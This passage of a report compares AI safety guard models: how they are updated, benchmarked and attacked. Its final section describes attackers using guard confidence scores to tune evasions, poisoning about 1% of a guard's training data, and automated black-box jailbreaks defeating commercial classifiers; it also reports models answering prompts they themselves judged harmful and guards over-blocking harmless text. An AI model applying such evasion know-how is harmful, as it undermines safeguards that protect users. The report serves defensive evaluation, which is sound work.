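| Hard items, 760 easy harmful, 140 easy harmless | 2,980 | 12 | 32 | 94.0 |
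| Hard items, 380 easy harmful, 280 easy harmless | 2,740 | 4 | 6 | 98.6 |
| The whole batch | 4,000 | 11 | 8 | 97.3 |

The fourth row is the mixture Sangfor used. It has half as many easy harmful items and twice as many easy harmless ones as the row above, and it cut false alarms from 32 to 6. For role-play, where the guard had been blocking too much, using the wrong rates raised the share of harmful prompts missed from 2.3% to 4.7%.

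Leaving out the easy items lowered F1 by 8 to 9 points on both threats, according to the published scores. The role-play figure is doubtful because the recall and false positive rate reported for that test imply an F1 of about 94, not the published 89.4. The drop on role-play was therefore probably nearer 5 points.

Training on the whole batch worked about as well as training on Sangfor's mixture, scoring slightly lower on gambling and almost the same on role-play. Selecting items therefore mainly saves computing time, and the saving grows because every later round trains on the same items again. A team without a selection system could keep the whole batch.

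Keeping everything works only if the harmless items are about the same subject as the harmful ones, as Sangfor's are. If the harmless items were all about cooking, a guard could label every item correctly by treating any mention of betting as unsafe, and it would then block a charity's advice on how to stop betting.

New jailbreak techniques need a different mixture, because the guard may learn to treat the form itself as harmful. Sangfor mostly rewrites ordinary safe requests in the new form, and only 20% to 30% of its harmless items closely resemble harmful ones. Meta also trained Llama Guard 3 on borderline safe examples and on harmless prompts that language models tend to refuse. Meta reports a higher F1 than Llama Guard 2 on its internal test, and a false positive rate of 4.0% compared with 8.1%. The training data changed in other ways too, so the borderline examples may account for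 only part of the improvement.

Guards that learn rules instead of changing their weights can also overgeneralise. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich et al., 2026) describes a Google system that keeps a guard's weights fixed and turns users' reports of mistakes into written policies. In one example, co-workers may share information for routine coordination but not a client's insurance details, so a single broad rule would get one of these cases wrong. LiSA therefore adds narrower rules for each side when reports about similar cases disagree. Without these narrower rules, its average F1 across three benchmarks of privacy and agent safety fell from 0.962 to 0.931.

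### Tainted data

A guard that learns from reports will also learn from false ones. Users may disagree about what is harmful, blame the guard for a problem it didn't cause, or report a preference as a safety problem. Kim and colleagues simulated false reports by randomly reversing some of the reports' labels.

| Guard | Correct reports | 10% of labels reversed | 20% of labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
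| No adaptation | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Stores individual cases (Synapse) | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| Writes general rules (ReasoningBank) | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

All scores are F1, averaged over the three benchmarks. General rules scored higher than stored cases when the reports were correct, but not when a fifth of them were wrong. A rule based on a false report can affect many later decisions, while a stored case affects only similar inputs. Even so, every adaptive guard in the table scored higher with bad reports than the fixed guard did with none.

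LiSA held up best because it waits for evidence before using a broad rule. It counts how often the rule has proved right, s, and wrong, c, and calculates

$$\text{confidence} = Q_{\delta}\big(\text{Beta}(1+s,\ 1+c)\big)$$

The Beta distribution describes how accurate the rule might be, given its record, and Q takes a cautious estimate from its low end. If δ is 5%, the true accuracy has a 95% chance of being higher than this estimate. A rule that has been right once and never wrong gets a confidence of 0.22, while one that has been right ten times and never wrong gets 0.76. LiSA uses a rule only if its confidence passes a threshold, and operators can set a stricter threshold for rules that allow content than for rules that block it. With 20% of labels reversed, LiSA scored 0.854 without this check and 0.883 when it used a rule's plain success rate instead of the cautious estimate.

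Waiting also delays protection against a real new threat. Deliberate errors are harder to handle than random ones, because someone can send the same false report many times and make it look like consistent evidence.

*Rapid Poison*, a 2026 study of guards that learn from observed jailbreaks, found that contaminating about 1% of the training set could make a guard misclassify nearly all of the inputs an attacker chose. This is more serious than the result of Choi and colleagues' experiment, where false entries in a guard's memory mostly caused extra refusals.

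Sangfor keeps human confirmation as a safeguard for this reason, but its staff confirm only a description of the threat and at least 30 examples. Language models then write roughly 4,000 items, which go through automated screening. Ming and colleagues report that a general-purpose judge screens them badly. A betting guide and a warning against gambling share most of their vocabulary, for example, so the judge tends to flag both or clear both. Sangfor instead uses two sets of instructions based on the boundary that staff drew, one for finding harmless text among the items labelled harmful and the other for finding disguised harmful text among the rest. This screening can still fail because a language model applies the instructions, and it may miss the same things as the models that wrote the data.

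Held-out tests can catch what screening misses, provided the test items come from a source the attacker can't influence. They also need separate scores for each subject, language and format, because a narrow failure can be hard to see in overall accuracy. If 10 items in a test of 1,000 concern the affected subject and the guard gets all 10 wrong, its overall accuracy falls by only 1 percentage point. A 5-point allowance, like the one in Sangfor's release rule, would let that pass if it applied to a broad test.

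If a tainted update gets through, the operator can go back to an earlier version. Sangfor trains each version from the base model, so the weights from a bad round don't carry over to the next. The operator must also remove the bad data, or the next round will train on it again, and finding that data requires a record of which batch each item came from. An operator who applies each update on top of the last has to return to a copy saved before the contamination and then redo every later repair. In both cases, rolling back restores the weakness that the update was meant to fix.

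### Who does the work

The labour of an update falls on different people depending on whether the guard is hosted or downloaded.

| Task | Hosted guard | Downloaded guard |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a failure | The owner, from traffic and customers' complaints | The operator, from its own logs |
| Retraining | The owner | The operator, or the developer in some later release |
| Testing | The owner, then each customer for its own thresholds | The operator |
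| Installing the new version | The owner, for all customers at once | Each operator separately |

The hosted arrangement needs far less work in total, since one repair serves every customer. But customers also receive changes they didn't ask for. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its Moderation API and warns customers that policies based on its scores may need recalibration. Suppose a forum blocks any post that scores 0.8 or more for threats. If an upgrade lowers the score of a certain kind of threat from 0.82 to 0.75, the forum will stop blocking it even though its own rule hasn't changed.

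Such changes can be large. Perspective API is a free service for scoring toxic comments, launched in 2017 by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, and many researchers have used it to filter training data and grade language models. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) criticise Jigsaw for retraining it without providing a log of changes or letting users stay on an old version. They cite a 2023 test in which researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version of the service. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. The rescoring also changed the order of 37 language models in a public ranking.

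Hartmann and colleagues accept that Perspective needed retraining, because slurs and coded language change. The harm came from users not knowing when retraining happened. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) found that researchers who scored new model outputs but reused old published scores for the prompts could make models look less toxic than if they had scored both with the same version of Perspective. A company that compares this month's flagged messages with last year's could likewise wrongly conclude that abuse has fallen.

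People who download a guard are safe from unannounced changes but may wait a long time for a repair. Meta released Llama Guard 3 "as is", without warranty, in July 2024, and NVIDIA dates Llama Guard 4 to April 2025, about nine months later. Sangfor, by comparison, repairs its guard within about a day of confirming a threat.

An operator who can't wait for the next official release has to retrain the guard or pay someone to do it. Fireworks AI's *Llama Guard 7B* describes a service that uses LoRA to customise the first Llama Guard with a client's own data. The next official release won't include the client's repairs, so someone will have to make them again.

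Operators may also miss a new release. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) found that developers often put each version of a model in a separate repository on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. An operator who watches only the old repository could fail to notice the new one.

Old guards often stay in service. Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, an undated documentation page, names Llama Guard 3 8B as the model behind the company's hosted guardrails and adds that the model may change. Cloudflare's customers therefore depend on Meta to release a better guard and on Cloudflare to adopt it. Fireworks AI still lists the original Llama Guard, which Meta built on Llama 2, though the listing shows only that the model is available. It is hard to know how many operators run old versions, because a downloaded guard doesn't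 send usage data to its developer. Some operators have good reasons to keep an old version, since a newer release can score worse on some harms and every switch requires another round of testing.

Depending on a host also risks interruption. If a Cloudflare customer has set any harm category to "block" and the guard doesn't respond, Cloudflare blocks the request. This keeps unscreened text out, but a fault in the guard can then stop the whole service for ordinary users.

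Hosts can also withdraw a guard. On April 28, 2025, OpenAI gave customers six months' notice that it would shut down its text-moderation models, including "text-moderation-stable", according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. OpenAI had released the replacement, omni-moderation, in September 2024, as its *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) announced, so customers could test it before the shutdown. OpenAI still offers it as "omni-moderation-latest" more than two years after its release.

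Perspective's users face a harder move, because the service closes on December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* rules out direct help with migration. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, and its customers included the New York Times. Users on the support forum of Discourse, which makes software for online communities, have been discussing whether general-purpose language models can replace its Perspective plugin. Perspective's users will each have to choose and test new thresholds.

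Researchers will no longer be able to check or repeat earlier measurements. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that others can still study them, but nobody outside Google will be able to score new text with the old model. The operator of a downloaded guard, by contrast, can keep running it and comparing new guards with it long after the developer has stopped working on it.

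## Benchmarks: the coverage of open and proprietary guards compared

Operators who need to replace Perspective or an old copy of Llama Guard have dozens of guards to choose from. The main public source of comparisons is benchmarks, which run many guards on the same labelled items. Some cover both open-weight and proprietary guards. Benchmark rankings often disagree, so it matters how each team chose its test items, labelled them and set up the guards.

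### A test built from written policies

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, June 2025), one of the broadest comparisons, tested 14 open-weight and five proprietary guards. Its rules come from more than 150 policy documents, whereas earlier test sets mostly relied on lists of harms that each research team drew up itself. The documents cover eight domains: social media, human resources, finance, law, education, code generation, cybersecurity and general regulation. The finance rules come from reports by bodies such as the US Treasury, and the human resources rules from the codes of conduct of companies such as Apple and Google.

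They made the test items in five steps:

1. A software agent finds the policy documents and extracts their text.
2. A language model turns the text into more than 1,000 specific rules, grouped into more than 400 categories.
3. Language models with weak safety training write texts that break each rule, some blatantly and some subtly.
4. A language model makes a safe partner for each text by changing as few words as possible, so that the subject stays the same but the purpose becomes harmless, such as raising awareness.
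5. Language models rework both versions into statements, questions, instructions and conversations.

This produced more than 100,000 items, about half of them safe. Because paired items share most of their words, a guard can't do well by looking for alarming vocabulary. But a label is correct only if the language model followed its instructions, and "unsafe" means only that a text breaks a rule in one of the documents. Some of those rules cover gifts to employees or financial record-keeping, and a guard that ignores them may be working as its developer intended.

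Kang and colleagues ran each guard with its default settings. The next table gives F1 and then recall, in per cent, and excludes the items they altered to get past guards. The social media column covers messaging and posting platforms such as Instagram and X. The last row shows what a guard would score by flagging every item.

| Guard | Type | Social media | Finance | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
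| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | Open-weight | 76.0 / 85.1 | 86.5 / 77.1 | 80.2 / 86.2 |
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | Open-weight | 71.1 / 81.6 | 90.4 / 86.0 | 85.0 / 90.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | Open-weight | 62.1 / 54.8 | 58.5 / 60.6 | 83.5 / 75.9 |
| GPT-4o used as a guard | Proprietary | 76.8 / 78.1 | 85.9 / 75.6 | 83.9 / 90.2 |
| Bedrock Guardrail (Amazon) | Proprietary | 39.1 / 27.9 | 64.1 / 53.0 | 80.2 / 79.7 |
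| omni-moderation (OpenAI) | Proprietary | 22.0 / 14.7 | 16.6 / 9.1 | 59.1 / 46.9 |
| Azure Content Safety (Microsoft) | Proprietary | 20.2 / 12.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 3.3 / 1.8 |
| Flagging everything | | 66.7 / 100 | 66.7 / 100 | 66.7 / 100 |

The table doesn't include precision, but rearranging the formula for F1 gives it:

$$P = \frac{F_1 \times R}{2R - F_1}$$

WildGuard's precision on social media is 0.760 × 0.851 / (1.702 − 0.760), or about 69%, and Bedrock's is about 65%. About two-thirds of the messages each guard flags are therefore unsafe, and the 37-point gap in F1 comes mostly from recall. Out of 100 unsafe and 100 safe messages, WildGuard would flag about 85 unsafe and 39 safe ones, and Bedrock about 28 and 15. These numbers are approximate because the published scores seem to be averages over several platforms.

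Most of the guards made the same kind of mistake as Bedrock. Across all 19, precision on social media averaged 70% and recall 48%. Llama Guard 4 and the three moderation services had F1 scores below 66.7, the score a guard would get by flagging everything. Such a guard would be useless in practice, but on an evenly split test, missed harm lowers F1 far more than needless blocking does.

### Newer and larger versions

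Kang and colleagues also compared successive versions of Llama Guard on 23 kinds of harm from Instagram's rules. Average F1 rose from 29.4 for the first version to 60.5 for the fourth. The newer versions cover harms that the first one almost entirely missed, such as misinformation, where F1 rose from 4.5 to 69.2. On hate speech, a more familiar harm, the first version scored 76.9, the third 77.7 and the fourth 73.4.

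Some of the losses outside social media are much larger. On texts that break the European Union's data protection law, the score fell from 64.4 for Llama Guard 2 to 6.0 for Llama Guard 4. An operator who upgrades may therefore lose coverage that nobody thought to test, as with the updates to Sangfor's guard.

Kang and colleagues also conclude that larger guards are not always better. One of their two examples is Llama Guard 3, whose 1-billion-parameter version averaged 48.5 while its 8-billion-parameter version averaged 42.3. But the smaller model's labels seem to have been random. Its recall was between 44% and 53% in every domain, and the published scores imply a precision of 48% to 50%, which is what random labels would achieve on an evenly split test. The same model did well in another team's later benchmark, so the problem may be how Kang and colleagues set it up.

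### Which harms count

Two separate tests suggest that Azure's score of zero in finance mostly reflects which harms Microsoft built the service to detect, rather than a failure of the service. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test set of 2,275 items in finance, medicine and law whose harm is visible only to someone who understands a technical term. One prompt asks how to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. A haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the prompt is a request for help misleading investors.

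The next table compares F1 scores for financial prompts in the two studies.

| Guard | Type | Kang and colleagues | Choi, Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Open-weight | 86.5 | 84.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Open-weight | 49.6 | 74.3 |
| ShieldGemma 9B (Google) | Open-weight | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Proprietary | 16.6 | 0.0 |
| Azure Content Safety | Proprietary | 0.0 | 6.0 |

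The teams wrote their test items in different ways but largely agree about which guards miss financial harm. ShieldGemma, which anyone can download, does as badly as the two hosted services. Google designed it for four categories of harm, none of them financial misconduct, so a guard's list of categories explains these scores better than whether its weights are public.

Azure does far better on harms closer to ordinary content moderation. Choi, Kim and colleagues also ran the guards on a set of prompts that OpenAI published in 2023 to test its moderation service. Azure came first with 80.6, ahead of Llama Guard 3 with 79.1 and WildGuard with 72.0. On ToxicChat, the collection of real chatbot prompts, Azure scored 57.6, above Llama Guard 3 with 53.7 but below WildGuard with 70.7.

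A guard can also look too strict because it checks for more categories of content. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026) tests three guards on conversations between therapists and clients. OpenAI's service flagged 2% of the annotated material as unsafe, ShieldGemma 1% and Llama Guard 3 28%. About nine-tenths of Llama Guard's flags were for "specialized advice", a category that covers medical, legal and financial guidance and that the other two guards lack. Therapists routinely give such advice, so a counselling service would want to switch the category off, though the operator of a general chatbot might want to keep it.

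### Where the line falls

Two guards with the same categories can still get very different scores if one has a stricter default threshold. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by plotting each guard's precision against its recall as the threshold moves from strict to lenient, then taking the area under the curve. A perfect guard scores 100, and a guard that guesses scores about 50 on an evenly split test.

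The benchmark covers English and seven Southeast Asian languages, and includes four proprietary moderation services. The table gives scores for its general part, which consists of prompts from three existing test sets and human-corrected translations.

| Guard | Type | English | Southeast Asian languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o used as a guard | Proprietary | 94.9 | 92.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Open-weight | 94.1 | 90.6 |
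| Llama Guard 4 | Open-weight | 92.6 | 84.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Open-weight | 90.1 | 81.6 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Proprietary | 88.0 | 78.3 |
| LionGuard 2 | Open-weight | 85.6 | 72.7 |
| Lakera Guard | Proprietary | 82.4 | 72.6 |
| Azure Content Safety | Proprietary | 80.0 | 74.5 |
| Google Model Armor | Proprietary | 79.1 | 72.5 |

OpenAI's service is less than 5 points behind Llama Guard 4 in English, whereas it was 40 points behind in Kang and colleagues' social media test. The two gaps aren't directly comparable because the items and measures differ, but default thresholds probably account for part of the change. Tasawong and colleagues found that the F1 scores of ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B peaked at a threshold of about 0.1, far below the usual 0.5, so testing those guards at 0.5 understates what they can do.

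Operators of proprietary guards can't always take advantage of this, because some of the services return only a few levels, such as low, medium and high, instead of a precise score. That leaves the customer with few thresholds to choose from and may also have lowered the services' benchmark scores in the table.

Guards with no adjustable threshold pose a similar problem. Testers of Qwen3Guard, for example, have to decide how to count its "controversial" label. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) counted it as unsafe in a test of 14 open-weight guards on 79,331 prompts, and Qwen3Guard came first with a recall of 84%. Counting the label as safe would have reduced its recall to 47% and put it in tenth place.

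That ranking by recall is a poor guide, because a guard that flagged every prompt would rank first. Qwen3Guard flagged about 46% of the safe prompts. Flagging every prompt would give an F1 score of 70.7, and eight of the 14 guards scored lower.

About 85% of the prompts in this benchmark come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text fragments from the web. Harsh and colleagues labelled these prompts unsafe if any of seven scores from Perspective, an older proprietary classifier, was above 0.5. So for most items, the benchmark measures how closely a guard's labels match Perspective's.

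The guards' scores depend on where that cut-off is set. At a cut-off of 0.3, 91% of the benchmark's prompts count as unsafe and Qwen3Guard has a precision of 97%. At 0.7, 25% count as unsafe and its precision is 34%. Harsh and colleagues note that the leading guards keep their order at every cut-off, which supports the ranking but not the individual scores.

In the tests, Llama Guard 4 missed two-thirds of the unsafe prompts, and gpt-oss-safeguard missed three-quarters. Llama Guard 4 caught 81% of the violent prompts but only 12% of the profane ones, and profanity is not among the fourteen categories Meta built it to detect. Much of its low score therefore comes from prompts it was not meant to block. But it also caught only a third of the hate speech, which is one of Meta's categories.

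### General models as judges

GPT-4o scored at or near the top in the tests by Kang and colleagues and by Tasawong and colleagues, although OpenAI built it as a general-purpose model. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) reports results from BELLS, a benchmark from the French AI safety organisation CeSIA that mainly compares general-purpose models with products sold or released as guards. The researchers gave the general-purpose models a one-sentence instruction to classify a prompt as harmful or benign.

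The test has 990 plainly worded prompts, a third of them harmful, a third borderline and a third benign, and more than 5,000 versions disguised as jailbreaks. The overall score combines three rates:

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{4} D_{\text{direct}} + \tfrac{1}{4} D_{\text{jailbreak}} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \text{FPR})$$

Each D is the share of harmful prompts, either plainly worded or disguised, that the guard detects, and FPR is the false positive rate on plainly worded benign prompts. A guard that flags nothing and a guard that flags everything both score one half.

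The general models, which included versions of GPT-4, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, all beat the specialised guards. Meta's Prompt Guard and ProtectAI's LLM Guard detected none of the plainly worded requests about weapons of mass destruction or hacking. Some guards also flagged any prompt written in the form of a jailbreak, including a request for a hot chocolate recipe. The best specialised guard was NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, which used a general model, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

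Several of the researchers' choices favoured the general models. They tested only five specialised products in full, and some of these were not designed to judge content. Prompt Guard, for example, looks for signs of a jailbreak or an injected instruction, so a plainly worded question about bombs is outside its task. The researchers defend the comparison by arguing that an operator needs protection from both kinds of input. That argument supports not relying on Prompt Guard alone, but it doesn't show that specialised content classifiers work badly. Llama Guard 4, which is a content classifier, took only the plainly worded part of the test and still did worse than the general models in various categories of harm.

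*Safety-Flag* (Hu, September 2026) made a more even comparison, running general models and four dedicated guards on the same set of about 1,400 items. The items came from seven public test sets and were split evenly between harmful and harmless. The general models' results differed widely.

| General model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% |
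| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.7% | 24.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B flagged nearly everything, while OLMo-2-7B, a model of about the same size, missed more than half of the harm. The dedicated guards raised fewer false alarms than the general models, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. But Hu found that several of them missed more harm outside the categories their developers list.

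The two studies are consistent if judging content is a skill that improves with general ability. BELLS used some of the strongest models of early 2025, while most of the models in Hu's study had fewer than 10 billion parameters. *Omni-UBench* (2026), an October benchmark that covers several kinds of media, gives this idea some support. Two of its top three guards are general models. MiMo-V2.5, with 311 billion parameters, scored highest at 91.9, while the smallest model, with 3 billion, scored 32.3. The best dedicated guard, with 7 billion, scored 86.0.

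A company that already pays for a strong model could use it as a guard, but checking every prompt with a model as large as the one that answers could roughly double the computing bill. The CeSIA researchers acknowledge this trade-off and argue that critical uses justify the expense.

They also found that models don't always act on their own judgements of harm. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's behaviour was inconsistent with its verdicts on about 30% of prompts, and Mistral Large's was on more than half. In many of these cases, the model answered a question that it classified as harmful when asked. A separate check can therefore help even if the same model performs it.

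### Policies written by the tester

Scores for guards that take a written policy also vary partly with how well the tester writes the policy. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tests Llama Guard 4 and Shieldstral on posts from the social network Bluesky. Llama Guard flagged fewer harmless posts and did better overall when given Bluesky's rules instead of its own categories, but it still did worse than the general model that Meta had built it from. Shieldstral, which Mistral AI designed to take any policy, caught most of the harmful posts but flagged too many harmless ones.

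Artificial Analysis had to write policies for several of the guards in its June 2026 comparison. It used 7,232 prompts from three public sets: ToxicChat, the test set published with WildGuard, and XSTest, which pairs dangerous requests with harmless ones that use similar words. It gave the prompts without added instructions to guards that have their own categories, such as Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard. For gpt-oss-safeguard, the firm wrote a policy of about a page, with six worked examples and an exception for sensitive topics raised in education, news or fiction. This exception probably helps on XSTest, where the harmless prompts are of that kind, and guards that use their own fixed categories don't get this help.

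The firm's headline score is the average of the F1 scores on the three sets. Because the sets have equal weight, one prompt from XSTest, which has 450, counts as much as about 11 from ToxicChat, which has 5,083. This keeps the largest set from dominating, but it also makes a guard's rank depend heavily on a few hundred hand-written prompts.

Artificial Analysis concludes that no guard is best for every use. It recommends a guard that rarely blocks safe content for social platforms and creative tools, and one that misses little harmful content for clinical or child-safety services. It advises clinical and child-safety services to check recall on the harms in their own field, since an average over many harms can hide low recall on the one that matters to them.

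### Test questions that guards may have seen

Most of these benchmarks reuse public test sets, and developers may have trained their guards on the same prompts. A guard that has memorised the answers will score well without being better at recognising harmful content it has not seen.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten open-weight guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. For IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2, the gap between the two sets was 6.5 points.

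Young suggests that public prompts had leaked into the guards' training data. That may be true, but the new prompts also include harmful requests presented as research or business tasks, which are harder to recognise than many of the public ones. In addition, at least 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones, so a guard that tends to pass prompts will do better on the public group even if it has seen neither group before. Separating the effect of leaked prompts from these other causes would require new prompts of the same kind and difficulty as the public ones.

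The differences between the guards' gaps are still informative, because every guard was tested on the same two groups of prompts. Qwen3Guard had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%, but was 57 points less accurate on the new prompts than on the public ones. An operator who chose it for its overall score would have got a guard that missed most of the new harmful requests.

*GuardNet* (2026) gives an even starker example. A small detector from ProtectAI had an F1 of 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data, and 0.000 on 200 unseen prompts. *GuardNet* interprets this as memorisation. But the unseen prompts come from JailbreakBench, whose harmful prompts are plainly worded requests, and the detector is meant to spot injected instructions. Like the zeros in BELLS, this score could result from testing a guard outside its scope.

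Guards tend to do best on tests from their own makers, even when no prompts have leaked. In the comparison by Choi, Kim and colleagues, WildGuard scored highest on prompts in the test set released with it. OpenAI's service scored 79.0 on OpenAI's prompts and between 9.6 and 57.6 on five other sets. ExpGuard, the team's own guard, came first on their test with 93.3, ahead of WildGuard on 84.4. When they trained ExpGuard without the specialised data, which they had produced in the same way as the test, its score fell to 85.3, so nearly all of its lead came from training on similar items. That lead is useful to a bank that expects similar requests, but it is little evidence of how ExpGuard would handle harm in engineering or education.

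Contamination is harder to investigate in proprietary guards. Researchers can examine an open-weight guard for signs that it has memorised a test, and some developers publish the training data. The owner of a hosted service receives every test prompt researchers send, and outsiders can't find out whether the owner later trains on those prompts. Keeping the prompts private, as CeSIA did with most of BELLS, protects against leaks from published data but makes the results harder to check.

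### Versions and sponsors

Results for a hosted service apply to the version running on the day of the test. Kang and colleagues tested two generations of OpenAI's moderation models. The older one had F1 scores, out of 100, of 0.8 in cybersecurity and 0.0 in finance, and the newer one had 59.1 and 16.6. Choi, Kim and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 paper for the service. The near-zero scores they report for it look more like the older generation's, so they may understate how well the current service performs.

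A model's name doesn't always identify the version tested. *Aetheria* (2025), which presents a content-screening system, compares it with "omni-moderation-latest", a name that would stay the same if OpenAI replaced the model. Results for Azure also depend on the chosen cut-off, because Azure rates each category of harm 0, 2, 4 or 6. *Aetheria* counts anything rated 2 or more as harmful. Another team could reasonably choose 4, in which case the same service would miss more harmful content and block less overall.

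Many of the testers also have a stake in the results. NVIDIA was a partner in the Artificial Analysis comparison, which includes several of its guards. One of these, the *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), is dated June 2, the same month as the comparison. Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently, and it published every prompt, so others can repeat the test on the open-weight guards. Poly-Guard has a lead author who works partly for Virtue AI, a company that sells guards and helped fund the research, though none of the 19 guards tested is Virtue AI's. Choi, Kim and colleagues tested a guard they had built with the South Korean bank KakaoBank.

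Any influence a sponsor has on the results probably comes through which harms a test covers, which rivals it includes and which settings they run with. The earlier examples show that such choices can move a guard from first place to tenth. None of this suggests that anyone falsified a score.

### Open and proprietary guards as classes

The scores in Kang and colleagues' tests appear to favour open-weight guards. On social media, the median F1 was 60 for the 14 open-weight guards and 22 for the five proprietary ones. In finance, the medians were 54 and 17. But scores varied widely within both classes. In finance, they ranged from 0.0 to 90.4 for open-weight guards and from 0.0 to 85.9 for proprietary ones. The medians also depend on which guards the researchers included. Five of the 14 open-weight guards are versions of Llama Guard, and two of the five proprietary ones are successive versions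 of OpenAI's service.

The choice of guards matters even more for proprietary guards, because researchers can test only what companies sell to them. These products are moderation services, which companies built mainly to screen for a few familiar harms, and general models such as GPT-4o. No public benchmark includes the guards that Anthropic and OpenAI run inside their own products, which the CeSIA researchers acknowledge as a gap in their work. The only scores for Sangfor's guard come from the team that built it. Outsiders have therefore barely tested the guards on which companies have spent the most effort.

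In tests built independently by two teams, the moderation services from OpenAI and Microsoft, at their default settings, missed nearly all professional misconduct in fields such as finance and law. A bank or law firm that relies on one of them needs something more, which could be a strong general model or an open-weight guard trained on examples from its own field. Such training added 8 points to ExpGuard's score.

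Operators can also run a small test on their own traffic. If a guard catches 80% of 250 unsafe examples from that traffic, its true recall on similar traffic is probably within about 5 points of 80%. They would need a separate sample of safe messages to measure false alarms, and would have to repeat the test whenever the guard, the threshold or the traffic changes.

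## Adversarial tests: what open weights and closed services reveal

Benchmarks mostly test guards on harmful text that nobody has tailored to evade them. Attackers do tailor their text, and learning how the guard responds makes this easier, which is the main security argument for keeping a guard proprietary. The opposing argument is that outsiders can properly test and repair only the guards they can examine.

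The dispute over whether to keep guards secret or make them public applies only to services that an operator controls, because anyone who runs an open-weight language model on their own computer can leave the guard out.

### Four levels of access

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. An attacker with full access has the weights and can calculate how any change to an input would affect the guard. An attacker with access to scores can send inputs and see how confident the guard is about each. At the third level, the attacker sees only the final label or text. A guard inside a commercial chatbot amounts to a fourth level, because someone using a monitored account often can't tell whether the guard or the main model caused a refusal.

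Scores help attackers measure progress. If a new wording lowers a prompt's score from 0.95 to 0.85, the attacker knows the change helped, even though the guard still blocks the prompt. Coarser scores reveal less. Tasawong and colleagues had to reconcile several formats for their benchmark: OpenAI's moderation service returns any value from 0 to 1, Microsoft's returns a whole number from 0 to 7, Google's Model Armor returns a whole number from 0 to 3, and Lakera Guard returns one of five verbal levels.

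| | Open-weight guard | Hosted moderation service | Guard inside a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Public | Secret | Secret |
| Policy text | Built-in categories are public, but an operator's own policy can stay private | Short definitions of each category | Public summary at most |
| Threshold | Default is visible, but an operator's setting can stay private | Often unstated | Secret |
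| Training data | Public for some guards | Outline at most | Outline at most |
| Confidence scores | Exact | Exact, coarse or none | None |
| Update history | Each release is a separate file | Partial or none | Mostly unpublished |

OpenAI's service is an example of the middle column. Its documentation defines 13 categories of harm in a sentence or two each, and OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) outlines how the company collects training data. Neither source gives the score at which the service flags a text.

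An attacker's access also depends on how the operator uses the guard. If a company's chatbot uses an unmodified open-weight guard and an attacker finds out which one, the attacker can download an identical copy.

### The case for secrecy

The argument for secrecy is that attackers need feedback to learn what a guard lets through, and the owner of a proprietary guard can limit that feedback. This would make proprietary guards harder to defeat, because attackers would need more time and money, and some would give up or get caught.

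There is good evidence that feedback from a classifier helps testers. Anthropic reports in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that giving government testers direct access to its classifier scores sped up the discovery of weaknesses.

Nasr and colleagues provide a rough measure of how much secrecy helps a defence. MELON, one of the 12 defences they attacked, protects AI agents from instructions hidden in the material the agents read, and it relies partly on a prompt that the attacker is not supposed to know. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker had no knowledge of the defence, and 95% when the attacker knew its design and code. Secrecy therefore raised the share of attacks that failed from 5% to 24%, which is a worthwhile gain, though most attacks still succeeded. These figures come from a single defence, and MELON isn't a guard model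 of the usual kind.

Owners don't always limit feedback strictly. OpenAI's moderation service is free and returns a score for every category, though it restricts how fast customers can send requests. In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) sent about 600,000 queries to three commercial image-moderation services. They ran the larger-scale experiments on OpenAI's service because it is free.

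Withholding the scores may not be enough to protect a guard either. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* reports an automated attack that evaded the strongest guards in commercial use, using only feedback on whether each attempt was flagged. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports that this was the first automated attack to defeat OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 without starting from human-written jailbreaks.

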